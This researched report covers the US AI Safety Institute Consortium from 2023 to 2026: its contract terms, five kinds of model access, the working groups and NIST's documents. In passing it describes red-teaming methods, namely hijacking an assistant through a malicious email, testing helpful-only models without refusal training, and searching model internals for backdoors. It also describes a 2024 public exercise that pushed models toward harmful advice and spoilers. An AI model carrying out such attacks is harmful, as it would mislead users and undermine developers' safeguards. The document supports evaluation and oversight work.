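# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium and private AI security firms: membership, model access and what followed, 2023 to 2026

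## What the consortium was, and what access to a frontier model means

The AI Safety Institute Consortium is a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that helps the US government work out how to test artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs it and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. It had more than 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on 8 February 2024. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic were among them, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Some much smaller companies that test, monitor or protect others' AI systems also joined.

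Closer access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is valuable to such a company because some tests require turning off the model's safeguards or examining its internals, and because developers would rather learn of a flaw before release than after. Whether a small security firm gets closer to the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by joining a government body alongside them depends largely on the kind of access meant. For example, a firm can have a paid account with all three and still know nothing about how any of them protects its model files.

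### NIST, the institute and the consortium

NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, so its influence depends on others choosing to use them. It does not license AI models, and companies can legally ignore its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and managing the harms an AI system might cause.

President Biden gave NIST a much larger role in AI on 30 October 2023. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a 270-day deadline for guidelines: a generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework, a companion to its guide to secure software development, and procedures for red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The order also directed NIST to start work on benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

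A separate part of the order directed the Commerce Secretary to require companies building the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training plans, their red-team results and how they protected their model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The clauses on guidelines and reporting gave outside companies no right to see this information or the models themselves. Those clauses mention third-party evaluators once, as one of several groups the Energy Secretary should consult while building test tools. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct.

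Two bodies with confusingly similar names followed. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023, is a unit inside NIST whose own staff test models. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported that the institute would lead the government's work on evaluating the safety of advanced AI. It has since changed its name twice, and "the institute" here refers to it under all three names. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet available to the public, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

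The consortium consists of outside organisations that each sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under US law for joint research with a federal agency, and contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST did not promise to use what a member offered. The founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, described the members as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet. Commerce asked them to help write guidelines rather than to test the developers' models. The guidelines were to cover red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and the watermarking of synthetic content.

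A table that NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee in March 2026 makes the difference clearest by listing what the institute gains from each type of agreement. Memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers give it privileged access to models before and after release, and a waiver of the developers' terms of service so that government testers may try to break the safeguards. CRADAs and similar contracts give it private benchmarks and proprietary data. The consortium's members, more than 290 by then, are in this second row, as suppliers to the institute's testing. The slide was made two years after the consortium's founding and cannot prove that no member was ever given access to a model. The contract itself is better evidence, but the slide is NIST's own account of who provides what.

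### What a private AI security firm sells

A private AI security firm is a company that sells testing, monitoring or protection of AI systems. The definition excludes model developers, although they employ large security teams. It also excludes nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which measures what frontier models can do, and general consultancies such as PwC and EY, for which AI is one line of work among many. All of these also joined the consortium, so readers can learn little from a member list about how security firms fared.

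The statements NIST collected in 2024 give an idea of the members' range. Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up, makes software that tests and monitors AI systems, and maintains an open-source toolkit for evaluating applications that run on language models. Fortanix works on confidential computing, which keeps data and models in a sealed area of the processor while a program uses them. ObjectSecurity was developing "trusted AI" tools with the US Air Force and had worked with NIST on and off for nearly a decade. Preamble sells AI safety and security products and had contributed to the early drafting of the risk framework. Robust Intelligence offered its expertise for new industry standards.

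In the five launch-day quotations, the firms say they came to contribute technology and help shape standards. None mentions access to another member's models, but communications departments usually polish such quotations, so the omission is weak evidence of what the firms privately hoped for.

Whether a security firm needs the model developer's cooperation also depends on who its customer is. A bank that builds an assistant on a commercial model may hire a firm to attack it, and the firm can do most of that job without contacting the developer. But a firm that wants to tell a developer whether its next model is safe to release needs the developer's cooperation from the start.

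### Five kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) separates black-box access, where an auditor can only ask a system questions and see its answers, from white-box access to its inner workings. It adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer trained and deployed the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access and treats the time allowed as a separate matter. For security work, it helps to divide access slightly differently, into five kinds.

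The most common kind of access is through the public product or the paid interface, which anyone with an account can use. A firm needs this access to test whether a malicious email can hijack the bank's assistant, because the result depends on how the live model responds. It does not need it to review which files and payment tools the bank has let the assistant reach. Most outside evaluators (organisations other than the developer or the government that test a model) get no further access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a public product can hide what the model is able to do, and that query limits can leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result. An account also does not necessarily give a tester permission to attack the model, so the waiver in the institute's agreements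 is useful.

Testing before release may use the same methods as testing afterwards, but the developer can still repair the model or hold it back. Only a firm with early access can find a working attack on a new model before the public can. A firm doesn't need early access to monitor the bank's assistant for attacks, because the bank runs a model already on the market. How much a firm can do with early access depends heavily on how long it lasts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They say that testers can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities in one to three weeks.

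Access can also mean a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate filters that block harmful prompts or replies. If the model refuses to write working attack code, a tester learns something about its refusals but perhaps nothing about whether it could write the code. A "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse, removes that ambiguity. But a firm that wants to know how well the safeguards hold must test the normal version with all of them on. Developers have reason to be careful with the helpful-only version, because a dishonest evaluator could use it to mount a real cyberattack.

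Access to a model's internals includes its activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while it works on an input, and gradients show how a change in each internal number would alter the result. A tester can use these to search for backdoors (hidden triggers that make the model misbehave), which black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting. A firm doesn't need access to internals to build a filter that screens prompts and replies. Grey-box access falls between black-box access and full access to internals. It might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further on the tester's own data.

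A developer can let a tester run such analyses through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that grey-box and white-box access were still very limited at the end of 2025, and that the few trials of deeper access involved government institutes. This obstacle applies to closed models. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so a security firm can download them and study the model on its own machines without joining a consortium.

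The last kind of access covers the developer's own security arrangements and its records of past incidents, and involves little querying of the model. To judge whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could copy the weights, a firm would want to see access controls, system logs and incident reports, and to interview the staff who run these systems. It needs none of that to measure how often a model obeys a malicious instruction. Brundage and colleagues treat information security as one of four areas that an audit of a frontier developer should cover, and they note that companies already show sensitive material under controlled terms to penetration testers, the specialists they hire to break into their networks. Of the five kinds of access, this is the closest to what conventional security companies have long done.

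The five kinds of access are separate, and a firm can have one without the others. A penetration tester may know a developer's network well without ever prompting the model, and a red-teamer with an early helpful-only model may not know where the weights are stored. A claim that a firm "has access" to a frontier model is therefore nearly meaningless without the kind of access, its duration and its restrictions.

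Developers are reluctant to grant access for practical reasons as well as out of habit. Charnock and colleagues list leaks, misuse and the staff time that supervision takes. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a concern that applies most to commercial firms because they depend on having many clients. They argue that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site review can probably control these risks, as they do in other industries. This is an argument that wider access is feasible, which does not entitle any particular firm to it.

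### How to tell whether membership made a difference

Membership entitled a firm to any of the five kinds of access only if the contract, or another binding document that came with membership, granted it. General language about collaboration would not be enough.

Whether any firm in fact received access through membership is harder to establish. Good evidence would name the firm, the model and the kind of access, and would show that the access came through the consortium. That last point is difficult to show because a member firm can also test an unreleased model under its own contract with the developer. The public record is also incomplete. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluation contracts as bespoke and confidential, and say that developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them. A lack of published cases is therefore evidence against the idea that membership led to access,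 but does not quite rule it out.

Membership could also have benefits unrelated to model access. A small firm might gain a say in testing methods that its customers will later ask for, or regular contact with NIST's scientists and the developers' staff. It might also gain some prestige, though NIST now limits that. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, members may describe their role only in set wording, including a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any that it uses.

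## November 2023 to January 2024: what members signed

Recruitment began on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed the executive order. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), published in the Federal Register, invited letters of interest from any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants had to describe the role they wanted, their expertise and the products or services they would use. They needed expertise in only one of 17 listed fields, which included red-teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis.

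NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters and warned that it would treat nothing in them as proprietary. A firm with an unpublished way of breaking a model's safeguards could therefore safely describe it only in general terms.

NIST first asked for letters by 2 December, although it had promised in its notice to accept them on an ongoing basis. It eventually gave organisations 75 days, until 15 January 2024, and received more than 600 letters. When the consortium launched, it had about a third as many members. NIST was still signing up organisations that had applied in time, so it had not rejected all of the other 400 or so letters. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), NIST would tell each applicant whether it had been selected or declined, and might not consider late letters.

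NIST said it would choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis, so a place in the consortium is weak evidence of how good a firm's technology was, or of whether a developer would trust the firm with an unreleased model. The federal law on CRADAs, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires laboratory directors to give small businesses special consideration when deciding which agreements to enter. That may have helped some small firms get in, but it didn't entitle them to anything from the other members.

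### What NIST wanted members to do

The notice listed nine tasks for the consortium. Most were meant to produce guidelines like those the Commerce Department later described at the launch, with the addition of workforce skills. Members would also help make testing environments available. In a separate list of aims, NIST hoped to assess "test systems and prototypes" to inform later work on measurement. An unreleased commercial model might count as a prototype, but the notice does not mention testing one before release.

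NIST explained the plan to prospective members at a workshop on 17 November, before any had joined. The slides, *A USAISI Workshop*, divide the new institute's work into three parts. They put working groups, shared guidance and draft standards under the consortium, and evaluations and red-teaming under a separate part called implementation.

The same slides present earlier NIST consortia, such as one that characterises benchmark human genomes, as partnerships on "pre-competitive" challenges, which rivals can work on together because none of them expects to make its money from the answer. A large developer can see AI testing this way because it sells models, but a security firm often sells the testing itself. In remarks prepared for the workshop, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*, the speaker argued that nobody had a secret answer to safety and that the solution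 "cannot be secret", which was a warning to any firm whose business plan relied on a secret method.

### The contract and its predecessors

NIST published a reference copy of the contract in December 2023. According to the workshop slides shown to prospective members, "everyone signs the same one", so the blank form is good evidence of the terms that both OpenAI and a small start-up accepted. It doesn't show what either offered to contribute, which varied by member.

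The slides link to a sample contract of this kind from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a NIST centre where security vendors install their commercial products in a government laboratory. The centre's engineers and the vendors combine the products into an example system, and NIST publishes a guide so that others can copy it. The contract suits companies that bring finished products and want potential customers to see them working. It is less well suited to examining another member's secret, half-finished model.

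Both consortium contracts are very different from the CRADA that NIST signs with a single company. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is the template for that CRADA. The table compares the terms that matter most to a small firm.

| | Single-company template, 2018 | Cybersecurity centre's consortium contract | AI consortium's contract, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | None in the standard terms | None | $1,000 |
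| Confidential information | NIST may receive it and must protect it | The parties agree to exchange none | NIST does not pass it to non-federal members |
| Inventions from the joint work | Each party keeps title to its own | Public domain | Public domain |
| Who may use what a member contributes | NIST, as a loan | NIST only | NIST, and other members if NIST allows it |

### Money, working groups and NIST's control

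Under clauses 3.3 and 3.5, each member pays NIST $1,000 a year, and NIST does not fund members. The contract runs to January 2029, so the fees for the full term come to about $5,000, which even a start-up can usually afford.

If one person at a ten-person firm spends half a day a week on unpaid work for a working group, the firm gives up 1% of its total working time. The same half-day is a negligible share of a large developer's time. NIST could not pay for this work, because the U.S. Code defines a CRADA as an agreement under which the government may provide staff, facilities or equipment to its non-federal partners, but not funds. The definition also excludes procurement contracts, so a firm that wanted the government to pay it for testing models needed another kind of agreement.

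Clauses 3.6 and 3.7 give NIST the final say over working groups and steering committees. A firm could ask to join the red-teaming group, but it had no right to a place there and could not overrule NIST on what the group studied. *Big Law Firms, Seeking 'Seat at the Table,' Join AI Safety Consortium* (Lee, 2024) reported that in June 2024, four months after the launch, many of the law firms in the consortium were still waiting for their assignments.

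The contract set up five groups, and took much of their work from the tasks that the executive order had given NIST:

- **Risk Management for Generative AI** would work on the companion to NIST's risk framework.
- **Synthetic Content** would look at ways to authenticate, label and detect material that AI has produced.
- **Capability Evaluations** would develop guidance and benchmarks for auditing what models can do, especially where they could cause harm.
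- **Red-Teaming** would develop procedures that developers could follow when they attack their own models.
- **Safety and Security** would work on guidelines for managing the risks of the most capable models, which the order calls dual-use foundation models.

The last three suited a private AI security firm best. But in the Federal Register, the red-teaming task is to "enable developers of AI" to run the tests. An outside firm in that group would help write instructions for a developer's own staff, some of whom do work the firm would like to be hired for. The firm might still gain, because developers may need outside help to follow the published procedure, and the firm would already know it well.

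The list of groups had changed since November. The workshop slides proposed four, and put "pre-deployment testing" under the one on evaluating AI capabilities. The contract gave red-teaming and security their own groups, which was good for security firms, but it dropped the words "pre-deployment testing". This may not mean much, since a bullet point on a slide is only a topic for discussion, and a group could study how to test models before release without testing any. Still, a firm that left the workshop expecting to work on unreleased models would have signed a contract that did not mention testing them.

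NIST could also ask for new terms later. Clause 6.1 provides for amendments, and NIST required existing members to sign one in 2026.

### Confidential information and test results

Under clause 4.2, NIST does not pass one member's proprietary information to non-federal members, which include every private firm. Members who want to exchange such information, including proprietary details of a developer's model, must do so under a private agreement between themselves.

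If a developer tells NIST how its safeguards work, or shares the results of its own attacks on them, a security firm in the same working group sees none of it. NIST had little choice but to draft the clause this way, because the U.S. Code forbids it to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a partner supplies under a CRADA. The same rule lets the firm show NIST a new attack method without revealing it to the developers or to its own competitors. This protection is useful to small companies with little money for lawsuits.

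The only remaining route to model access is a private agreement with the developer, which was available to the firm before it joined. Membership might make the first conversation easier, because the firm's engineers would meet the developer's in a working group. But in the negotiation that follows, the developer still decides whether it wants outsiders testing its model, for how long and on what terms.

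Clause 4.5 puts a hold on publication, as research contracts normally do. The single-company template, for example, gives each side 30 days to read the other's paper before publication, so that neither accidentally discloses a trade secret or an unprotected invention. Such holds are harder on a security firm than on a university. An academic can usually wait a month to publish, but a firm that makes its name by being first to report flaws in popular products may lose most of the benefit if a competitor reports the same flaw in the meantime.

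The national security clause, 4.6, has no counterpart in the cybersecurity centre's contract. It keeps the results of testing specific models out of the consortium and refers to separate agreements for that work. NIST therefore expected somebody to test specific models and produce results too sensitive to share with 200 organisations. It reached separate agreements of this kind with individual developers from August 2024 onwards.

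This clause affected security firms more than most members. A university group that studies how people react to chatbots may never do work that touches on national security. But the executive order, as published in the Federal Register, lists cybersecurity with biotechnology and critical infrastructure among the "national security dangers" of AI, and it includes powerful offensive cyber operations among the abilities that make a model dual-use. A measurement of how well a particular model can break into computer networks is probably the most interesting thing a security firm could tell a developer or a government, but it is also the clearest case of a result that the consortium would not handle.

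### Inventions, contributions and publicity

Under an ordinary CRADA, each party may own what its employees invent, and the company gets the first option on a licence to inventions by NIST's researchers, according to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009). Investors in a small technology firm care about these rights.

Under clause 5.1, members dedicate the inventions they make in the consortium's work to the public domain, where anyone may use them. This makes sense because if 200 organisations help to write a test and one of them then patents it, the other 199 have worked for that company's benefit, and few developers would adopt the test. But the rule is harder on a firm whose only product is testing than on a developer that still has its model to sell, because a larger competitor can immediately use what the testing firm has given away.

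The clause covers what members invent in the consortium's work, not tools they finished beforehand. A careful firm would have kept dated records of what it already had.

Clause 5.2 covers what members contribute, such as software, data or a model. Under the cybersecurity centre's contract, each member grants only NIST the right to use its contribution. The AI consortium's contract also allows NIST to let other members use it. A security firm could benefit from working with another member's dataset, but NIST could also open the firm's own software to competitors. The firm could limit that risk by offering staff time instead, since the call for members allowed them to contribute only expertise.

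The contract also keeps a rule from the cybersecurity centre's version that members may not reverse engineer what other members provide. This is awkward for a security firm, because security research often involves taking a product apart against its maker's wishes. Sending prompts to a model and recording the replies is probably not reverse engineering. Reconstructing a hidden safety filter from its behaviour may well be, and so may some of the work testers do on a model's internals to look for backdoors.

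Clauses 7.4 and 7.5 of the original contract already limited advertising. The limits protect buyers, who might otherwise think membership was a mark of quality, when places were allotted in order of application.

### The case that the contract opened a way to the models

The contract can also be read more generously, with some support from its text. NIST's call explicitly asked for models, and at the workshop NIST described members' models as a critical part of the consortium. According to NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023), one purpose of the workshop was to work out how to use shared "data, models, compute". The research plan attached to the contract covers evaluations, red-teaming, security and control, much of which is hard to do without a model.

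Clause 5.2 is the best evidence for this reading. NIST had a contract ready that let only NIST use a contribution, and it widened the permission to include other members. If a developer had contributed an early model, NIST could have let a security firm in the red-teaming group test it without changing the contract further. Someone at NIST presumably thought members would want to use one another's contributions.

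In a later memorandum with the Commerce Department, the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) described the institute and the consortium together as having been set up to build a capability for "direct evaluations of advanced AI models". If the consortium was meant to help with these evaluations, its members may have had another reason to expect access to some models.

The contract permitted access, but a security firm could test an unreleased model through the consortium only if a developer offered the model, NIST accepted it, and NIST then let the firm use it. The contract did not require any of these steps. A developer could be a member in good standing while contributing only a few employees' time, because the call listed expertise, products, data "and/or" models as contributions. NIST had also said that it could not guarantee to use what members proposed.

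Each member signed an agreement with NIST, not with the other members. A start-up that felt shut out could complain to NIST, but it had no agreement with OpenAI or Google under which to demand anything. The closest thing to a mutual duty in the call is the expectation that participants will "work collaboratively" with NIST staff and with each other. A developer would meet that expectation by attending meetings and commenting on drafts.

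Developers also had little reason to contribute unreleased models. NIST would decide which other members could use a contributed model, and those members included the developer's direct competitors. A developer that wanted a particular security firm's opinion could hire that firm under a confidentiality agreement and keep full control. Clause 5.2 makes much more sense for things members lose little by sharing, such as benchmarks, test software and datasets.

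The memorandum's sentence covers both the institute and the consortium, and would be true even if the institute did all the direct evaluation while the consortium worked on methods. The memorandum also doesn't bind any member of the consortium. NIST's practice in another programme suggests that it saw access to outside systems as something to cover in a separate agreement. In that programme, ARIA, NIST assesses AI systems that other organisations submit, and it wrote a separate contract, the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, to cover the transfer of software and access credentials.

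### A ten-person firm and an unreleased model

An imaginary ten-person firm has written software to measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. The software puts the model in a simulated company network and counts the machines the model takes over. The firm wants to test a developer's next model before release, use what it learns to improve the software, and sell the improved version to banks. To get a useful measurement, it needs pre-release access and probably a helpful-only version of the model.

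The firm sends NIST its letter in November 2023, offering expertise in red-teaming. It leaves out the technique that makes its simulation hard for a model to recognise, because NIST will not treat the letter as confidential. NIST accepts the letter. The firm signs the contract, pays $1,000 and asks to join the group on capability evaluations. NIST agrees, though it could have assigned the firm to a different group.

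At an early meeting the firm's founder asks how to get the developer's next model. NIST cannot order the developer to supply it. If the developer has already told NIST something confidential about the model, clause 4.2 prevents NIST from passing it on. The founder can approach the developer's representative during a break. That conversation may be the most useful part of the firm's membership, but the representative can refuse the request.

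If the developer is interested, it could contribute the model to the consortium, and NIST could allow the firm to use it under clause 5.2. But NIST could allow others to use it too, so the developer's lawyers would almost certainly prefer a private contract that names the firm, the version of the model, the dates and the people who may see the results. That contract would give the firm access, but the firm could have signed it without joining the consortium.

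If the test goes ahead inside the consortium after all, the firm might find that the model took over 14 of the 20 machines in the simulated network. That result concerns a specific model's ability to attack computers, so it falls under clause 4.6 and belongs in a separate agreement. The firm cannot simply present it to its working group. It could probably still contribute general lessons, such as how many runs a tester needs before the score stabilizes, which might improve the group's guidance. If the firm wants to publish those lessons itself, it has to allow for the hold in clause 4.5.

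The firm hopes to live on its software, and it still owns the version it had before joining. If its engineers invent a better way of scoring attacks while doing the consortium's work, clause 5.1 puts the invention in the public domain. The firm may still sell a product that uses it, and customers may pay for support, regular updates or people who know how to run the test. But a large cybersecurity company can build the same method into its own product for free. The founder would do better to develop the commercial version separately, under the private contract with the developer, and to take to the consortium only what the firm can give away without hurting its business.

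The firm can tell the banks that it belongs to the consortium, within the limits of clauses 7.4 and 7.5. It cannot claim that NIST tested or recommends the software, which is the assurance a bank's security department would most want.

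## 2024: who joined and what the working groups did

NIST published the consortium's founding member list in February 2024. The list has 225 entries but 224 different names, because Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI systems, appears twice. Five of the members are provisional, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters.

### The member list

In the table below, each name counts once, under what seems to have been its main business at the time. Two units of one university count as two members if NIST listed them separately. A company counts as a model developer if it trained its own general-purpose models and they were an important part of its business.

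| Kind of member | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 38 | Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Scripps College and 35 others |
| Model developers | 13 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Databricks, Google, IBM, Imbue, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Stability AI |
| Banks, card networks and investment companies | 10 | Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Regions Bank, U.S. Bank, Vanguard, Visa, Wells Fargo, Wintrust |
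| Nonprofit evaluators | 8 | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Humane Intelligence, METR, MLCommons, SecureBio, UL Research Institutes |
| Private AI security firms | 7 | Citadel AI, Cranium AI, Enveil, Fortanix, ObjectSecurity, Preamble, Robust Intelligence |
| Established security and defence companies | 7 | Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Dark Wolf Solutions, Northrop Grumman, Palantir, SAIC, stackArmor |
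| AI audit and governance firms | 5 | BABL AI, Credo AI, Lumenova AI, ORCAA, Trustible |
| Others | 136 | Trade associations, hospitals, software companies, state agencies, the New York Public Library and many more |

Private AI security firms made up about 3% of the list, or 5% with the audit and governance firms. Some of the classifications are debatable. Fortanix and Enveil protect many kinds of sensitive data, not only data in AI systems. Scale AI is counted among the others because it mainly sold training data, but it also tested models. A looser rule would count Adobe, Apple and Salesforce as model developers. However these companies are classified, security firms remain a small minority.

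The seven firms also needed different things from the developers. Enveil sells encryption that lets customers search or analyse data without decrypting it, which does not require access to unreleased models. Cranium AI's software helps companies find and secure the AI systems they already use. Robust Intelligence sold automated tests of models and a filter for their inputs and outputs, so it had more to gain from early access.

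Some small companies may have taken part through a member organization without being listed themselves. OpenPolicy, a member that represents a coalition of technology companies, promised to contribute benchmarks and tools on the coalition's behalf.

The consortium kept growing after the launch. In May, NIST's chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi, said it had around 270 members, including all the big names in industry and smaller businesses that made tools (Haddad, 2024, *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi*). She also said the consortium helped NIST do more work than its own small staff could manage.

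### What members expected and what they did

The launch statements NIST collected are mostly offers of help. Civic Hacker, a small software company, said it was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos. Taraaz, a human rights group, offered its experience in adversarial testing and evaluating AI in several languages.

FAR AI came closest to discussing access to frontier models. It looked forward to applying NIST's findings to "our work red-teaming frontier models". FAR AI described this work as already under way, so it seems to have expected better methods from NIST rather than an introduction to the developers.

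Quick Heal Technologies, an Indian cybersecurity company, was more open than most about the prestige of joining. Its managing director called the collaboration a sign that India's cybersecurity industry was ready for the global stage. The company is not on the February list, so it presumably joined later. A small firm could reasonably value such recognition even if it never got access to an unreleased model.

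Members' accounts of the work are less detailed. Mica Endsley, who led outreach for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, told Federal News Network that the consortium was just starting up and that she expected most of the work to take place on the messaging service Slack. This would have let a small firm's engineers exchange ideas with the developers' staff without the firm paying for travel, but it would also have left little public record.

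White, Malaika and colleagues reported that people from the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm had joined all five working groups. An open-source foundation can draw on a large community for this, but a ten-person company would probably have had to choose between the groups.

Other members seem to have waited much longer to begin. The Free Software Foundation was on the February list, but in an item dated 8 October its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) still described its participation in the future tense. Together with the law firms that were still waiting for assignments in June, this suggests that at least part of the consortium started slowly. The October item also gave the number of participating institutions as more than 600, which is the number of letters NIST received, not the number of members.

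These accounts come from a professional society, an open-source foundation and a campaign group. A security firm in the red-teaming group may have been much busier than these groups, or may have received no replies to its messages.

### The five groups and NIST's documents

In June, Tabassi told NIST's advisory committee in *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) that the working groups "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order. NIST had already released four drafts on subjects close to the groups' work on 29 April, 81 days after Raimondo announced the members. NIST's staff had therefore probably done much of the writing before most members could contribute, so a match between a group's title and a document's title is weak evidence that the group wrote the document.

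The **Risk Management for Generative AI** group matches AI 600-1, a companion to NIST's risk framework that describes the risks of generative AI and suggests actions to manage them. There is better evidence of members' involvement in this document than in the other drafts. In June, SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, said that as a consortium member it was pleased to take part in developing it.

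A security researcher could also have helped with AI 600-1 without working for a consortium member. The text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* credits feedback from NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group, for which NIST had recruited volunteers in 2023, before the consortium existed. Tabassi told Haddad that any individual could sign up, subject to some security restrictions.

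Although SIIA was a consortium member, it also sent its criticisms through the public comment process, which was open to everyone until 2 June. Membership had not made the public route unnecessary. This does not prove that NIST had ignored SIIA in the working group, because trade associations often put on record what they have already said in private.

The letter also shows that members wanted different things. The draft marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", meaning organisations should treat them as a minimum. SIIA objected that this would burden small and medium-sized companies, and asked for guidance written for them. It also asked NIST to present third-party audits as suggestions rather than essential steps. A small security firm might have welcomed the guidance, but the softer wording on audits would have weakened a recommendation that could bring it customers.

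**Synthetic Content.** AI 100-4 covers ways to label AI-generated material, trace its origin and detect it. Tabassi described the task to Haddad as a survey of the available techniques. Digimarc, a member that sells digital watermarks, had a commercial interest in the subject, but there is no good evidence that it or any other member shaped particular passages. NIST accepted public comments on this draft too.

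A firm that sold detection software could have NIST measure its product without joining the consortium. In April, NIST announced a challenge in which some participants would submit programs that generate text and others would submit programs that try to distinguish that text from human writing. Tabassi said that anyone could take part if their software worked with NIST's interface, and that small and medium-sized companies had joined earlier NIST evaluations.

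NIST reported on the capability evaluation and red-teaming tasks together. The results it listed include ARIA, a programme for assessing systems that other organisations submit; Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance; and the first draft of AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models.

Anyone could download Dioptra, whether or not they belonged to the consortium. Security firms could build on it for free, but so could their customers and competitors.

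**Safety and Security.** This group was probably at least partly responsible for AI 800-1. In September, SIIA (2024) urged NIST to work closely on the document with "Consortium Task Force 5.1", which, judging by its number, was apparently part of the fifth working group, before finishing it. Abbate and Lekas, both SIIA staff, also asked the institute to use the consortium to "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft".

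SIIA's request for the task force's involvement is the nearest thing to a complaint in the members' accounts. It suggests that the task force had not already gone through the draft thoroughly. But SIIA also had its own motive for asking, because it thought parts of the draft demanded too much of developers, and more work in the consortium would have given industry another chance to change them.

Organisations outside the founding list also commented. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended reorganising the first draft around the life cycle of a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* responded to the second draft and drew on the work of that organisation's own group of 20 people from leading AI laboratories, industry, universities and civil society. The group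 gave outsiders another place, besides the consortium, to discuss these subjects with developers' staff.

Influence over such documents can be valuable even though NIST's guidance is voluntary. SIIA pointed out that lawmakers had begun to build the guidance into legislation, citing Colorado's AI law. If a firm helped write a testing procedure, its customers might later be legally required to follow a similar one. It is unclear how much more influence a small member had than a non-member who sent in a good comment.

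### The public red-teaming exercise

The best-documented hands-on testing of the period was an exercise that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST's support in autumn 2024. Humane Intelligence was a consortium member, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round as part of ARIA. Consortium members had no privileged place in that round. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that anyone in the United States could take part.

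According to Kennedy and colleagues, 457 people enrolled. The participants attacked three language models in three invented settings. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

NIST's partner then drew a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for a second round, held on 24–26 October at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four model owners had applied to have their office tools tested. The tools used generative AI for tasks such as making video from text and answering questions about documents. Two teams tried to produce failures in six categories of risk and judged how useful AI 600-1 was as a guide for such testing.

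Kennedy and colleagues do not name the models, so one or more of them may have been a frontier model. They call the targets of the exercises "aligned production models", which implies that the models were already in use with their normal safeguards. In the second round, the testers had black-box access through a dedicated testing interface, close to what a customer gets from a public product. Nothing in the account suggests that the testers received a helpful-only version, a model's internals or information about a developer's own security.

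*Red Teaming 2*, by a humanities scholar who took part in the exercise, describes conversations with staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House, and with engineers from Microsoft and Meta. The scholar earned these conversations by scoring well in an open competition. A small security firm might have joined the consortium hoping for the same contacts.

The same participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report documenting the team's attacks was never published, and hinted that the change of administration in January 2025 was the reason. Kennedy and colleagues later discussed the exercise at a workshop, but companies choosing which testers to hire could not read the original report.

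NIST had assigned the testing of frontier models outside the consortium. At the June meeting where Tabassi spoke, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented a plan for a new government capability to test these models directly and share the results with their developers. She described the consortium as a group that supported the institute. There is no public evidence that a working group tested a frontier model in 2024 with more than ordinary access.

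### The December meeting

Members met in person for the first time on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland, ten months after the launch. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* puts the membership at more than 290 organisations. It gives no attendance figure and does not say which members spoke, so it does not show how many small security firms attended.

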